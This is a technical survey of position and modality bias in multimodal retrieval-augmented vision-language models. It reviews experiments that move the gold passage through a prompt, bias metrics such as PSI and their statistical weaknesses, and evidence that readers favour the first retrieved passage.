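# Position and modality bias in multimodal retrieval-augmented models

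## How these systems read retrieved evidence, and what counts as bias

A multimodal retrieval-augmented model retrieves passages and images from a collection and passes them to a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that takes images as well as text. The VLM then writes the answer. Developers build these systems because a model alone recalls rare facts unreliably, and because a retrieved passage shows the user where an answer came from. Even when a retrieved item's content stays the same, the answer can change depending on where the item appears in the prompt and whether it is given as text or as an image. An effect of the item's place is called position bias, and undue reliance on either text or images is called modality bias. Published studies disagree about the direction of both biases.

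### From photograph to answer

In knowledge-based visual question answering (KB-VQA), a system answers questions about an image using facts from outside it. For example, a photograph of Dresden's main railway station doesn't show who operates the station. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested a typical system on this question, among others, in *Lost at the End*.

The retriever searches the collection. *M2IO-R1* (2025) describes a design in which an embedding model turns the query and every document into vectors, lists of numbers in which related items lie close together. The retriever then returns the k documents that best match the query. Liu, Gu and colleagues used a variant that keeps several vectors per item. It searched 98,000 Wikipedia passages for one benchmark and 51,000 for another, and ranked 50 candidates for each question. At most 20 passages went into the prompt.

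The VLM that receives the retrieved passages is called the reader. Its prompt contains, in order, an instruction to answer in a short phrase, the image, the question, and the numbered passages. An item's slot is its position among the passages, counted from zero, so slot 0 holds the first of k passages and slot k−1 the last. A retrieved item that contains the answer is a gold item, and the rest are distractors. A good retriever supplies distractors that are hard to dismiss. For the Dresden question, the top-ranked distractor was about Munich. The reader is not retrained for the task and writes the most probable next token at each step, so the same prompt nearly always gives the same answer. This lets an experimenter compare two orderings of the passages question by question.

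OK-VQA and InfoSeek are two of the three benchmarks that recur in this field. *OK-VQA* (Marino, Rastegari and colleagues, 2019) has 14,055 questions about everyday photographs in ten areas of knowledge. One shows a teddy bear and asks which American president is associated with it. Much of this is common knowledge. *Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2023) estimates, from a sample of 500 questions, that people can answer 70.8% of OK-VQA without a search engine. The same paper introduces InfoSeek, which asks for finer detail, such as the year the particular church in the picture was built. InfoSeek contains 8,900 questions written by people and 1.35 million generated from the database Wikidata.

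*Encyclopedic VQA* (Mensink, Uijlings and colleagues, 2023) introduces E-VQA, a benchmark of 221,000 question-answer pairs about species and landmarks. Each pair is matched with up to five images, for about a million combinations in all. The benchmark includes two million Wikipedia pages and marks the section that supports each answer. PaLI, a leading VLM of the time, got 13.0% right without retrieval, while a system with perfect retrieval reached 87.0% on the questions that need only one page. That gap makes E-VQA useful for studying bias, because if a model can answer without retrieval, moving the gold passage doesn't change its answer, which hides any position effect.

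### Tokens, attention and the causal rule

The reader processes its whole prompt as one sequence of tokens. A text token is a word or part of a word. For images, the model cuts the picture into square patches and turns each into a token. In *Who is in the Spotlight*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) resized their pictures to 616 by 644 pixels, which gives a grid of 22 by 23 patches, each 28 pixels to a side, or 506 tokens. Images use many tokens. When Liu, Gu and colleagues removed the picture from their InfoSeek prompts, the prompts shrank by a median of 611 tokens.

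Tokens exchange information through attention. In each layer the model computes a score z for how relevant token j is to token i, and converts the scores into weights:

A(i,j) = exp(z(i,j)) / Σ exp(z(i,m)), where the sum runs over all m ≤ i, and A(i,j) = 0 for j > i.

Token i then takes in a mixture of the tokens in these proportions. The weights are never negative and sum to one, so giving one item more weight leaves less for the others. The restriction to j ≤ i is the causal mask, which lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Passage 2 can therefore draw on passage 1, but not the reverse. For the same reason, the model can use the question while processing the passages only if the question comes before them.

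In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyzed the effect of the causal mask over many layers. Suppose each of three tokens attends equally to itself and every token before it. After one layer, the last token is a mix of one third of each token. After two layers, the mix is 61% the first token, 28% the second and 11% the third, because the second and third tokens already contained some of the first when the last token drew on them. Wu and colleagues proved that in a network with attention alone and suitably bounded weights, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added, regardless of what the tokens mean.

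Real models do not collapse in this way. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute this largely to residual connections, which carry each token's vector past the attention step unchanged. If attention and the residual path count equally, the tokens in the toy case end with shares of 32%, 24% and 44%, with the middle token receiving the least. Position encodings, which represent where tokens stand relative to one another, also shift influence towards recent tokens when they favour nearby text. In 30 pairings of model and dataset, the theory's predicted shares were close to the measured influence of each token. But these tests measured influence rather than accuracy, and the earliest tokens of a retrieval prompt belong to the instruction, not to any passage. The theory gives good reason to expect some dependence on position,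 but it does not establish what form that dependence takes in a particular reader model.

### Position bias

Position bias is a change in a model's answer caused only by where an item appears in the prompt. The test is to reorder the retrieved items while keeping their content, the question and the image the same. Since the evidence is the same, the answer should not change. The pattern is called primacy when the model uses the first items better, recency when it uses the last items better, and a U-shape when it uses items at both ends better than those in the middle.

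These terms owe their currency in retrieval research to a text-only study, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, which a journal published in 2024. The authors took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, paired each with one Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, and added 9, 19 or 29 distractors from a retriever. Then they moved the gold paragraph. With 20 documents in the prompt, accuracy was as follows:

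| Model | Gold in slot 0 | Gold in slot 9 | Gold in slot 19 | No documents | Gold document alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 53.8% | 63.2% | 56.1% | 88.3% |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9% | 56.8% | 60.1% | 48.3% | 76.1% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 31.5% | 81.9% |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 55.3% | 55.0% | 35.0% | 83.4% |

The U-shaped curve varied by model even in the study that made it famous. The best-known result is GPT-3.5-Turbo's score of 53.8%, which is lower than its score with no documents. Claude-1.3's score varied by about four points, and LongChat-13B showed primacy with little recovery at the end. In a further test, the smallest Llama-2 model, with 7 billion parameters, showed only recency, while the larger Llama-2 models showed the U-shaped curve.

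Only a small part of the position effect can be explained by models having learned that search engines put their best result first. Such learning would give them some reason to favour slot 0, which is a fair objection to calling the effect a bias. Liu, Lin and colleagues tested this explanation by shuffling the distractors and telling the models that the order was random. Accuracy fell slightly when the gold document came first and rose slightly when it was elsewhere, but the curve of accuracy by position was still U-shaped.

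Their comparison of architectures suggests that the causal mask contributes to the bias. Flan-UL2, whose encoder can use later documents when processing earlier ones, varied in accuracy by only 1.9 points with the position of the relevant document on inputs no longer than those it was trained on. On longer inputs, the U-shaped pattern returned. *HELMET* (2024), which tested prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, found that the pattern had shifted, with models generally doing best when the relevant text was near the end of the prompt, although Llama-3 still favoured the beginning.

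### Modality bias

The effect of an item's modality is harder to test than the effect of its position, because a picture and a passage seldom carry the same information. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) pair a passage about a grey, overcast sky with a photograph of a clear blue one and ask models what colour the sky is. A model's modality preference is how far it follows the text or the image in such conflicts, whatever the reason.

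Modality bias is reliance on text or images beyond what the strength of the evidence warrants, so measuring it requires a measure of that strength. A preference for one source may be reasonable. Suppose a photograph supports the answer "blue" and a passage supports "grey". The sensible answer is "grey" if the photograph is heavily blurred, and "blue" if most of the passage's words have been replaced with random ones. Barua and colleagues blurred images and replaced words to varying degrees, and the four VLMs they tested shifted towards the more legible source.

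Barua and colleagues obtain one by asking the model the same question with no evidence, with the text alone and with the image alone. Each time they record the log-odds of the text's answer against the image's answer. Call the starting value π, the change that the text brings e(T), and the change that the image brings e(V). With both sources present, their model predicts log-odds of

s = β(T)·e(T) + β(V)·e(V) + π.

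If both weights β equal one, each source counts as much when both are present as it does alone. The ratio β(T)/β(V) measures the bias, and a value above one means the model overweights text relative to images. Suppose the text is strong evidence, with e(T) = 4, the image is weaker evidence for the opposite answer, with e(V) = −2, and π is zero. If the weights are 0.8 for text and 1.2 for images, then s = 0.8 × 4 + 1.2 × (−2) = 0.8. The model gives the text's answer even though it overweights images, so simply counting answers would wrongly indicate a bias toward text.

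In *When Modalities Conflict*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a similar separation using a different method. They measure the model's uncertainty about each source alone as entropy, the spread of its probability over possible answers, and vary the difficulty of both sources. For example, an image might show a red square while the text says its colour is that of a morpho butterfly's wings, which are blue. They then look for the balance point, the difference in uncertainty at which the model follows text and image equally often. A balance point of zero means the model has no inherent preference. If the text has to be clearly easier than the image before the model follows both equally often, the model leans towards images.

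Both methods are limited because they measure bias against the model's own confidence. A VLM that is far too confident in a garbled passage shown alone could be scored as unbiased when it follows that passage over a clear photograph that contradicts it. Accuracy on each form of evidence alone provides a check that doesn't depend on the model's confidence. *Compose and Fuse* (2025) found that when modalities conflicted, models often followed one other than the one they handled best.

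The order of the evidence can also affect the results of a modality test. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026), which disputes the widely reported preference for text, found that swapping the order of a passage and an image can change which one the model follows, so a test that always puts the image first may be measuring the effect of position instead.

### Recall@k and its assumption

Developers commonly judge a retriever by recall@k, the share of questions for which the gold item is among the first k results. *RAGalyst* (2025) defines the score for a single question as a yes or no. If the gold passage about Dresden station ranks seventh, the retriever fails at k = 5 and succeeds at k = 10. At k = 10, a gold passage ranked first scores the same as one ranked tenth, and raising k can never lower the score.

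Retrieval recall is a good measure of the whole system only if the reader can use an item wherever it appears in the list. Liu, Gu and colleagues reject this assumption for KB-VQA because they found that their readers favour the first passage. *Lost in the Middle* had already given reason to doubt it: going from 20 retrieved documents to 50 added about 1.5 points of accuracy for GPT-3.5-Turbo and about 1 for Claude-1.3, and accuracy levelled off long before recall did. However, a longer list also contains more distractors, so this result does not isolate the effect of position.

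Some older measures reward an early rank. Mean reciprocal rank gives a gold item in first place a score of 1 and one in seventh place 1/7. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (2025) objects that such measures assume that a human judges the results and that an item's value falls steadily down the list, which may not match how a model uses its prompt. *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) defends measures that ignore order, citing evidence from text-only systems that removing the discount for later positions leaves a measure's performance almost unchanged. It concedes, however, that a position-aware measure may track accuracy better where the reader is sensitive to order. Choosing a measure therefore requires testing the reader's sensitivity to order.

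### Kinds of evidence

The most direct test of position bias is to move the gold item while keeping everything else fixed. This shows whether position alone changes the answer and how the effect varies by position. Because the experimenter chooses the position, the test cannot measure how often the gold item appears in a bad one in ordinary use.

When text and image evidence conflict, a model's answer shows which source it followed, but this indicates bias only if the experiment controls for the strength of each source. Testing the same passage as text and as a rendered passage, which is an image of the same words, avoids much of this problem. Any difference in the answers must then come from the format, though difficulty reading small print could produce much the same result as a bias against images.

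Comparing a model's answers with and without retrieval tests whether accurate text can do harm. Some answers that are correct without the text become wrong when it is added, which is called recorruption. The comparison counts these cases but doesn't show what causes them, because the added text both competes with the image and lengthens the prompt.

Observing what systems retrieve and cite shows whether images reach the reader and whether the answer credits them. These observations cover whole systems on their usual material, where form, quality and rank vary together, so their separate effects are hard to identify. Interventions change a suspected cause, such as the order of the items, the instructions, the training data or the attention weights, and check whether the bias changes too. Accuracy alone can mislead in these tests, because a reader may improve equally at every position and remain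 as biased as before.

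## Tests that move the correct item and find a U-shaped curve

The main evidence for a U-shaped curve in multimodal retrieval comes from *Who is in the Spotlight*. Yao, Liu and colleagues put one gold item and two distractors in the prompt and moved the gold item from first to middle to last. They averaged accuracy over ten randomized runs of each arrangement.

The test has three versions. The text version uses queries and passages from the MS-MARCO passage-ranking benchmark, with distractors on the same topic as the gold passage. The image version uses ChartQA, a set of questions about charts. For a question about Lebanon's youth unemployment rate in 2020, for example, the distractors are similar charts for Sweden and Idaho. The mixed version uses VEGA, in which each item is a picture with a paragraph, and the distractors are unrelated pairs drawn at random. The models tested were OpenAI's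 GPT-4o and three open models of at most 11 billion parameters, all from 2024.

| Evidence | Model | Top | Middle | End | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text (MS-MARCO) | MiniCPM-v2.6 | 53.21% | 49.63% | 50.75% | 0.0358 |
| | Qwen2-VL-7B | 41.82% | 38.10% | 38.82% | 0.0372 |
| | Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 31.99% | 29.92% | 30.95% | 0.0207 |
| | GPT-4o | 50.83% | 45.13% | 46.79% | 0.0570 |
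| Images (ChartQA) | MiniCPM-v2.6 | 59.11% | 55.06% | 55.93% | 0.0405 |
| | Qwen2-VL-7B | 48.59% | 47.90% | 51.14% | 0.0324 |
| | Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 22.56% | 21.03% | 20.19% | 0.0237 |
| | GPT-4o | 73.33% | 70.59% | 81.25% | 0.1066 |
| Mixed (VEGA) | MiniCPM-v2.6 | 50.57% | 45.99% | 46.71% | 0.0458 |
| | Qwen2-VL-7B | 38.91% | 35.44% | 39.23% | 0.0379 |
| | Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 24.96% | 22.72% | 22.02% | 0.0294 |
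| | GPT-4o | 75.57% | 70.21% | 74.62% | 0.0536 |

Accuracy is lowest in the middle slot in ten of the twelve rows, which is why the paper calls the curve U-shaped. The top slot is the best in nine rows and beats the middle in all twelve. The U is lopsided, because the top beats the middle by an average of 3.3 percentage points and the end beats it by only 2.2, or 1.5 without the single large result for GPT-4o on charts. Llama-3.2 shows no U on charts or mixed items, where its accuracy falls steadily from top to end.

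In six of the ten U-shaped rows, one end is also only 0.7 to 1.1 points above the middle, while the standard deviation across runs is about one point. If the ten runs were independent, the standard error of a difference between two averages would be about 0.45 points, so these rises would be about 1.5 to 2.5 standard errors. The drop from top to middle is well supported, but the recovery at the end is much less so, except for GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL on charts and mixed items. *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-Image Vision-Language Models* (Tian et al.) likewise found that GPT-4o did better with images at both ends than in the middle.

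Some text distractors may also support defensible rival answers. For a query asking on what day President Obama declared the Iraq war over, one of the paper's illustrations gives 14 December 2011 as the correct answer, while the gold passage in another is a news item dated 21 October 2011. Moving such passages may change which answer the model picks, and the score then counts a rival answer as a failure to find the evidence. The paper also doesn't report accuracy without any retrieved items, so the table can't show how many answers the models already knew.

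The published version adds tests of five more models, including Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3 Opus, on ChartQA with three items. It reports a U-shaped curve for all five but gives no accuracies. Its limitations section still lists Claude 3 as a model for future work.

### The Position Sensitivity Index

To put a number on the bias, Yao, Liu and colleagues define a Position Sensitivity Index (PSI):

PSI(p) = mean accuracy of the p best positions − mean accuracy of the p worst positions.

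With p = 1, PSI is the best minus the worst, as in the last column of the table. For MiniCPM on text, the best position is the top and the worst is the middle, so PSI = 0.5321 − 0.4963 = 0.0358, or 3.58 percentage points. A larger p averages over more positions. Suppose five slots have accuracies of 60%, 55%, 50%, 52% and 58%. Then PSI(1) is 60 − 50 = 10 points, and PSI(2) is 59 − 51 = 8 points.

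Primacy, recency and a U-shape can all produce the same PSI. In the table, Llama-3.2 has similar values for two different curves. It scores 0.0207 on text, where the curve is a U, and 0.0237 on charts, where accuracy only declines. A developer can therefore infer from a high PSI that order matters, but not where to put the best item.

PSI also favours weak models, because a model that answers few questions correctly has little accuracy to lose. To compare models of unequal ability, *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) instead divides accuracy at the worst position by accuracy at the best. On the VEGA items, the two measures rank the four models in opposite orders. By PSI, GPT-4o is the most sensitive, followed by MiniCPM, Qwen2-VL and Llama-3.2. By the ratio, Llama-3.2 is the most sensitive (0.88) and GPT-4o the least (0.93). Both measures are valid, but PSI counts how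 many answers in a hundred depend on order, while the ratio shows what share of its best accuracy a model keeps at the worst position.

### Does multimodal evidence make the bias worse?

Yao, Liu and colleagues conclude that interaction between modalities intensifies position bias. Their index rises from text to charts in three of the four models but falls in Qwen2-VL, from 0.0372 to 0.0324. From text to mixed items, it rises by one point in MiniCPM, by 0.9 in Llama-3.2 and by less than a tenth of a point in Qwen2-VL, but falls in GPT-4o from 0.0570 to 0.0536. Most of these changes are no larger than the spread between runs. The only large change is GPT-4o's rise to 0.1066 on charts, which occurs with images alone rather than a mix of images and passages.

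Each modality also has its own dataset, and MS-MARCO, ChartQA and VEGA differ in their questions, their difficulty and how the authors chose the distractors. Any of these could change PSI. The authors' follow-up shows that distractors matter. They gave Qwen2-VL five items, all relevant at first, then replaced more and more of the distractors with unrelated images from another dataset, TextVQA. When 80% of the items were unrelated, accuracy was up to 5% lower, and PSI was lower too. If unrelated distractors weaken the position effect in general, the VEGA figures understate it relative to MS-MARCO, which would strengthen the authors' case. Either way, a fair comparison of modalities needs the same questions and facts in each form.

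### Longer lists, and how much of the growth is noise

Tan, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Order Matters*, had already reported that VLMs pay special attention to the beginning and end of a multimodal prompt. Placing the important content there raised performance by an average of 17.8% in visual question answering. Yao, Liu and colleagues object that this earlier work used only a few candidates, four for example, and that real systems retrieve more. Their own comparison of modalities uses three. On ChartQA alone, however, they went on to test lists of 5, 10, 15 and 20 charts, moving the gold chart through every slot. They report that accuracy in the middle kept falling as the list grew, while accuracy at the ends changed little. PSI grew in every model:

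| Items (k) | MiniCPM-v2.6 | Qwen2-VL-7B | Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | GPT-4o | Expected range from noise alone, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.024 | 0.107 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.052 | 0.065 | 0.113 | 2.33 |
| 10 | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.097 | 0.119 | 3.08 |
| 15 | 0.108 | 0.134 | 0.105 | 0.137 | 3.47 |
| 20 | 0.119 | 0.137 | 0.118 | 0.152 | 3.74 |

The paper fits PSI as a linear function of the logarithm of the list length k, PSI = α ln(k) + β. For Llama-3.2 it reports α = 0.035 and β = 0.010, with R² = 0.986, and it reports that all four slopes (α) are between 0.030 and 0.040. At a slope of 0.035, each doubling of the list would add about 2.4 points to the gap between the best and worst slots.

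These slopes do not follow from the table. A least-squares fit to its values gives 0.038 for MiniCPM, 0.061 for Qwen2-VL, 0.047 for Llama-3.2 and 0.022 for GPT-4o, so only one of the four is in the stated range. Slopes calculated from the endpoints alone range from 0.024 to 0.055. The stated line for Llama-3.2 fits well from five items upwards but predicts 0.048 at three items, twice the value in the table.

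Other figures in the prose of *Who is in the Spotlight* also differ from its tables. The prose has GPT-4o's index rising from 0.028 to 0.082, where the table has 0.107 to 0.152, and MiniCPM's rising from about 0.018 to 0.060, where the table has 0.040 to 0.119. It describes Llama-3.2 in particular as relatively sensitive on mixed items, with a PSI of about 0.045, although its tabulated value of 0.0294 is the lowest of the four. These mismatches appear in both the preprint and the conference version. The tables agree with one another at three items, which makes them more reliable than the prose, but the stated slopes remain unreliable.

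A more general problem is that the gap between the best and worst slots would grow with the number of slots even if the reader had no position bias. Suppose the reader is equally accurate in every slot, but each slot's measured accuracy has a random error. Best minus worst can never be negative, so these errors push it above zero, and more slots widen it by giving more chances of an extreme error.

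Statisticians know the size of this effect exactly. Minitab's *Unbiasing constants d2(), d3(), and d4()* lists the expected range of independent normal errors, shown in the last column of the table above, which rises from 1.69 standard deviations for three positions to 3.74 for twenty. *Expressions for the First Two Moments of the Range* (2025) plots the same quantity for samples of up to 1,000 and finds that it follows the logarithm of the sample size. A straight line against ln(k) fits the five noise values in the table with R² = 0.997, better than the reported fit for Llama-3.2. Pure noise would therefore also produce a good logarithmic fit, so such a fit is not evidence of a law about bias.

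How much of the reported growth this could explain depends on the error in each slot's accuracy. The standard deviations in the three-item table are about one point. Errors of that size alone would produce a PSI of 0.017 at three items and 0.037 at twenty, a rise of 0.020. This is 19% of the rise reported for Qwen2-VL, 22% for Llama-3.2, 26% for MiniCPM and 45% for GPT-4o. If the ten runs were independent, averaging them would cut the error to about a third of a point, and the shares would drop to between 6% and 14%. Real differences between the slots complicate the estimate, because noise then adds unequal amounts at different list lengths. With one-point errors, though, noise can't add more than 0.037 at twenty items.

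Noise probably does not account for most of the growth in the three open models, but the case against noise is weaker for GPT-4o. Noise could produce the whole rise only if the errors were about 2 points for GPT-4o and 4 to 5 points for the others. Samples of roughly 100 to 170 questions would give errors of 4 to 5 points at 50% accuracy. The authors do not state how many questions they used, and repeated runs over the same small set would not reveal this kind of error. They also don't state which p they used for the longer lists, and a larger p would reduce the noise.

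A better measure would fix the positions in advance. One option is the average accuracy of the first and last slots minus the accuracy of the middle slot, which has an expected value of zero when there is no bias, however long the list. This difference is 2.35 points for MiniCPM on text but only 0.35 for Llama-3.2 on charts, where the curve is not U-shaped. Alternatively, an experimenter can use half of the questions to pick the best and worst slots and measure the gap between them on the other half.

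Yao, Liu and colleagues also tried two remedies on ChartQA with Qwen2-VL, a symmetric reordering of the evidence and a prompt meant to equalize the positions. They report that reordering raised average accuracy from 49.21% to 55.35% and lowered PSI from 0.0324 to 0.0279, while the prompt raised accuracy to 53.62% and lowered PSI to 0.0247. They describe both trials as using five items, but the baseline figures match Qwen2-VL's three-item test, where its three accuracies average exactly 49.21% and its PSI is 0.0324. For five items, the table gives a PSI of 0.052. Either the trials used three items or the baseline comes from a different test. If they used three, moving the gold chart to a better position can't fully explain the gain from reordering, because the model's best single position gave only 51.14%.

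### The attention maps

To look for a cause, the researchers examined attention inside Qwen2-VL and Llama-3.2 with three items in the prompt. They took the attention weights from key words in the text, such as names and numbers, to the patches of the gold image, and coloured each patch by its weight.

They chose which layer to display by measuring how concentrated the attention was. Their sparsity score is one minus the ratio of the attention weights' entropy to its maximum possible value, so 0 means attention is spread evenly over all patches and 1 means it is all on a single patch. In Qwen2-VL, the score was 0.42 at layer 3, 0.72 at layer 14 and 0.68 at layer 24. On a grid of 506 patches, a score of 0.42 corresponds to attention spread evenly over about 37 patches, and 0.72 to about six. Llama-3.2 had nearly the same profile. They took layer 14 to be the layer where the model most actively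 connects words with image regions.

At that layer, their map of the Lebanon chart is darkest when the chart comes first, palest when it is in the middle, and in between when it comes last. The model attended to the relevant labels and bars in all three positions, but with different strength. They read this as confirmation that the model neglects the middle item.

The maps are weaker evidence than they look. They do not measure how much attention the image received in total, because the authors rescale the weights before colouring the maps. They subtract the smallest weight in a region and divide by the difference between the largest and smallest, so doubling every weight in the region would leave the map unchanged. The authors also define summary scores for the region and for the whole image but report no values for them, so the argument rests on a few pictures.

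The order of attention across positions also doesn't match the order of accuracy. On charts, Qwen2-VL was most accurate with the gold item at the end, where its attention should have been highest if attention explained accuracy. Llama-3.2 was least accurate with the gold item at the end, even though the maps show attention recovering there. Attention may well contribute to position bias, but testing that requires changing the attention weights and seeing whether the answers change.

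### Multiple-choice tests of order

Another line of work varies the order of answer options and of modalities. In *Do Multimodal LLMs Understand Order?*, Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen VLMs on multiple-choice questions about images, drawn from MMMU, CVQA and MMBench. The models' predictions were sensitive to both kinds of order. They also examined whether this sensitivity depends on the question's difficulty, its subject and the type of image, and whether remedies developed for text also work for VLMs.

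Multiple-choice tests move a short answer option that stands next to the question, while retrieval tests move a page or picture in which the model has to find the answer. Options also carry letters, and a model may prefer one letter. Suppose a model reads every option correctly, knows half of the answers and picks A whenever it doesn't know. It scores 100% when A is always correct and 50% when A is never correct. This kind of guess would score nothing in an open retrieval test.

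The multiple-choice and retrieval tests can give very different results for the same model. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the best-minus-worst measure to both, using only text. They put the correct option at each of the four letters in turn in the multiple-choice test, and the gold document at five of twenty positions in the retrieval test. In English, without reasoning or worked examples, Qwen3-235B had a gap of 12.1 points on multiple choice and 2.3 on retrieval. The gaps were 8.1 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, 3.6 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2, and 15.3 and 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model. Adding five worked examples to the multiple-choice prompt raised Qwen3-1.7B's gap to 56.9 points, so the examples can themselves introduce a bias.

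Li and colleagues tested retrieval with 500 questions per language, so each accuracy has a standard error of up to 2.2 points. If the errors at the five positions were independent, noise alone would produce an expected gap of about 5 points between the highest and lowest accuracy, more than any of the large models showed in English. The true noise is smaller because the same questions appear at every position, but gaps of two or three points are still compatible with no position bias. The multiple-choice gaps, measured on about 14,000 questions, are far larger than chance would produce. Overall, these results show little sign of the strong U-shaped curve of 2023 in recent large text models, at least with twenty documents in English.

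Shuffling the options is a weaker test of position bias than moving the correct one. In *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark for VLMs, a random shuffle changed accuracy by only 0.33 points and left the ranking of models intact. This shows that option order does not determine how the models compare on the benchmark, but the models could still be biased. A model that strongly prefers A scores the same before and after a shuffle if the correct answers were already spread evenly over the letters. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* separated accuracy by the position of the correct option. Models of the LLaVA family favoured the first position throughout, and their accuracy at the worst position was 33% to 67% of their accuracy at the best. For Qwen models, this ratio was at least 85%.

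The order of whole modalities can matter as much as the order of options. *OMHBench* (2025) supplies three pieces of context, one each as text, speech and an image, and tests Gemini 3 Flash with all six orders. Accuracy varied by up to 12.5 points for the same chain of reasoning. That figure is the largest of several gaps between the best and worst orders, so selection inflates it too. *Mitigating Vision Text Order Bias in Vision Language Model* (2026) attributes a preference for images before text to training data in which that order is the most common.

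Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, come closest to combining the two kinds of test. They presented each question to 18 VLMs in six orders and counted the questions on which at least one order changed the outcome. On average, reordering answer options changed the outcome for 36% of questions, reordering ranked text documents for 26%, and reordering a mixture of texts and images for 50%. The strongest model overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had rates of 11%, 8% and 25%. The higher rate for mixed evidence is consistent with the claim that multimodality worsens the bias, but the comparison has the same weakness, because the mixed questions come from different datasets. A language model also judged the answers to the mixed questions, whereas fixed rules scored the others.

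These flip rates don't show which positions a model favours, and they include changes from one wrong answer to another. Like PSI, they can rise but never fall as the experimenter tries more orders. Paruchuri and colleagues deal with this by also running the same order six times. On a set of medical questions with several images each, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer on 3% of questions when the order stayed the same and on 10% when it varied. For the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 10% and 14%, so most of its apparent sensitivity to order appeared even without reordering.

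## Tests on visual questions that find the first passage favoured

In tests on KB-VQA, Liu, Gu and colleagues moved the gold passage through lists of retrieved Wikipedia passages and found that VLMs did much better when it came first. Performance usually did not recover at the end of the list, as it would in a U-shaped curve. On both benchmarks, all three readers scored 16 to 26 percentage points higher with the gold passage first than with it last. The differences in *Who is in the Spotlight* were smaller. With three items, most gaps between the best and worst positions were between 2 and 6 points.

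### The paired design

The researchers built three prompts for each question. From the retriever's 50 candidates, they chose the highest-ranked passage that the benchmark marks as supporting the answer (the gold passage) and the nine highest-ranked passages without that mark (the distractors). Each prompt listed all ten, with the gold passage in slot 0, 4 or 9 and the distractors in the other slots in order of rank. The picture, question and instructions were the same in all three prompts.

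For 142 of the 496 InfoSeek questions, the top 50 contained no passage marked as supporting the answer, so the researchers inserted one from the dataset. Excluding questions with inserted passages changed no gap by more than 1.9 points.

When the gold passage leaves slot 0, the top-ranked distractor moves up from slot 1 to replace it. The gap therefore reflects the distractor's better position as well as the gold passage's worse one.

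The tests used 496 questions from InfoSeek and 500 from E-VQA, and covered three open models: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B. InternVL3-8B is built on a Qwen2.5 language model, so the three models are not fully independent.

The researchers measured uncertainty with a paired bootstrap. They resampled the questions 10,000 times, allowing repeats, recalculated the gap between first and last position each time, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on E-VQA, the gap was 26.4 points and the interval ran from 22.2 to 30.6. If each position had been tested with different questions, the interval would have been about six points either side instead of four, because differences in difficulty would no longer cancel out. Unlike repeated runs, the bootstrap also captures the error from using a limited set of questions.

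### Accuracy by slot

The table gives accuracy in per cent. Where three figures stand together, they are for lists of 3, 10 and 20 passages.

| Reader | Benchmark | Gold passage first | Gold passage in the middle | Gold passage last | Gold passage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InfoSeek | 48.0 / 45.2 / 43.5 | 40.3 / 32.3 / 26.6 | 41.1 / 28.6 / 26.0 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | E-VQA | 65.0 / 63.2 / 62.8 | 53.8 / 38.6 / 33.0 | 50.0 / 36.8 / 34.0 | 70.2 |
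| InternVL3-8B | InfoSeek | 44.4 / 40.1 / 38.7 | 28.8 / 23.8 / 20.6 | 31.7 / 22.2 / 19.8 | 50.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | E-VQA | 63.2 / 59.1 / 54.9 | 45.9 / 36.5 / 29.4 | 45.1 / 35.9 / 29.6 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | InfoSeek | 55.0 / 51.6 / 50.4 | 41.5 / 33.9 / 31.9 | 40.7 / 35.5 / 32.9 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | E-VQA | 67.4 / 65.6 / 66.4 | 52.4 / 44.4 / 40.8 | 53.4 / 47.4 / 46.0 | 72.2 |

With ten passages, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 45.2% of the InfoSeek questions correctly when the gold passage came first, 32.3% when it was in the middle and 28.6% when it came last. With the gold passage alone it scored 54.4%. Adding nine distractors therefore lowered its accuracy by 9 points when the gold passage came first and by 26 points when it came last.

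In *Lost at the End*, accuracy on lists of three passages was 8 to 17 points lower when the gold passage was second (slot 1) than when it was first (slot 0). Moving it from slot 1 to slot 2 changed accuracy by only a tenth of a point on average. This looks more like an advantage specific to the first passage than a gradual decline along the list.

The gap between the first and last positions averaged 13.5 points in lists of three and 21.4 points in lists of twenty. The researchers chose both positions in advance, so the extra positions in a longer list can't inflate this gap as they inflate PSI.

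The size of the gap depends on how strictly the researchers scored the answers. On E-VQA they accepted any answer that contained the correct text. When they required an exact match, the gap for Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 26.4 to 17.8 points. InfoSeek's official scorer is strict, and a looser rule widened the gap there from 16.5 to about 23 points. Under similar rules the gaps on the two benchmarks differ by one to four points, so most of the difference between the reported gaps comes from scoring.

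The gap persisted in larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL. On InfoSeek, it was 14.5 points for the 3-billion-parameter version, 16.5 for the 7-billion version and 10.5 for the 32-billion version. The largest version had the smallest gap, but three sizes of one model on one benchmark are not enough to establish a trend.

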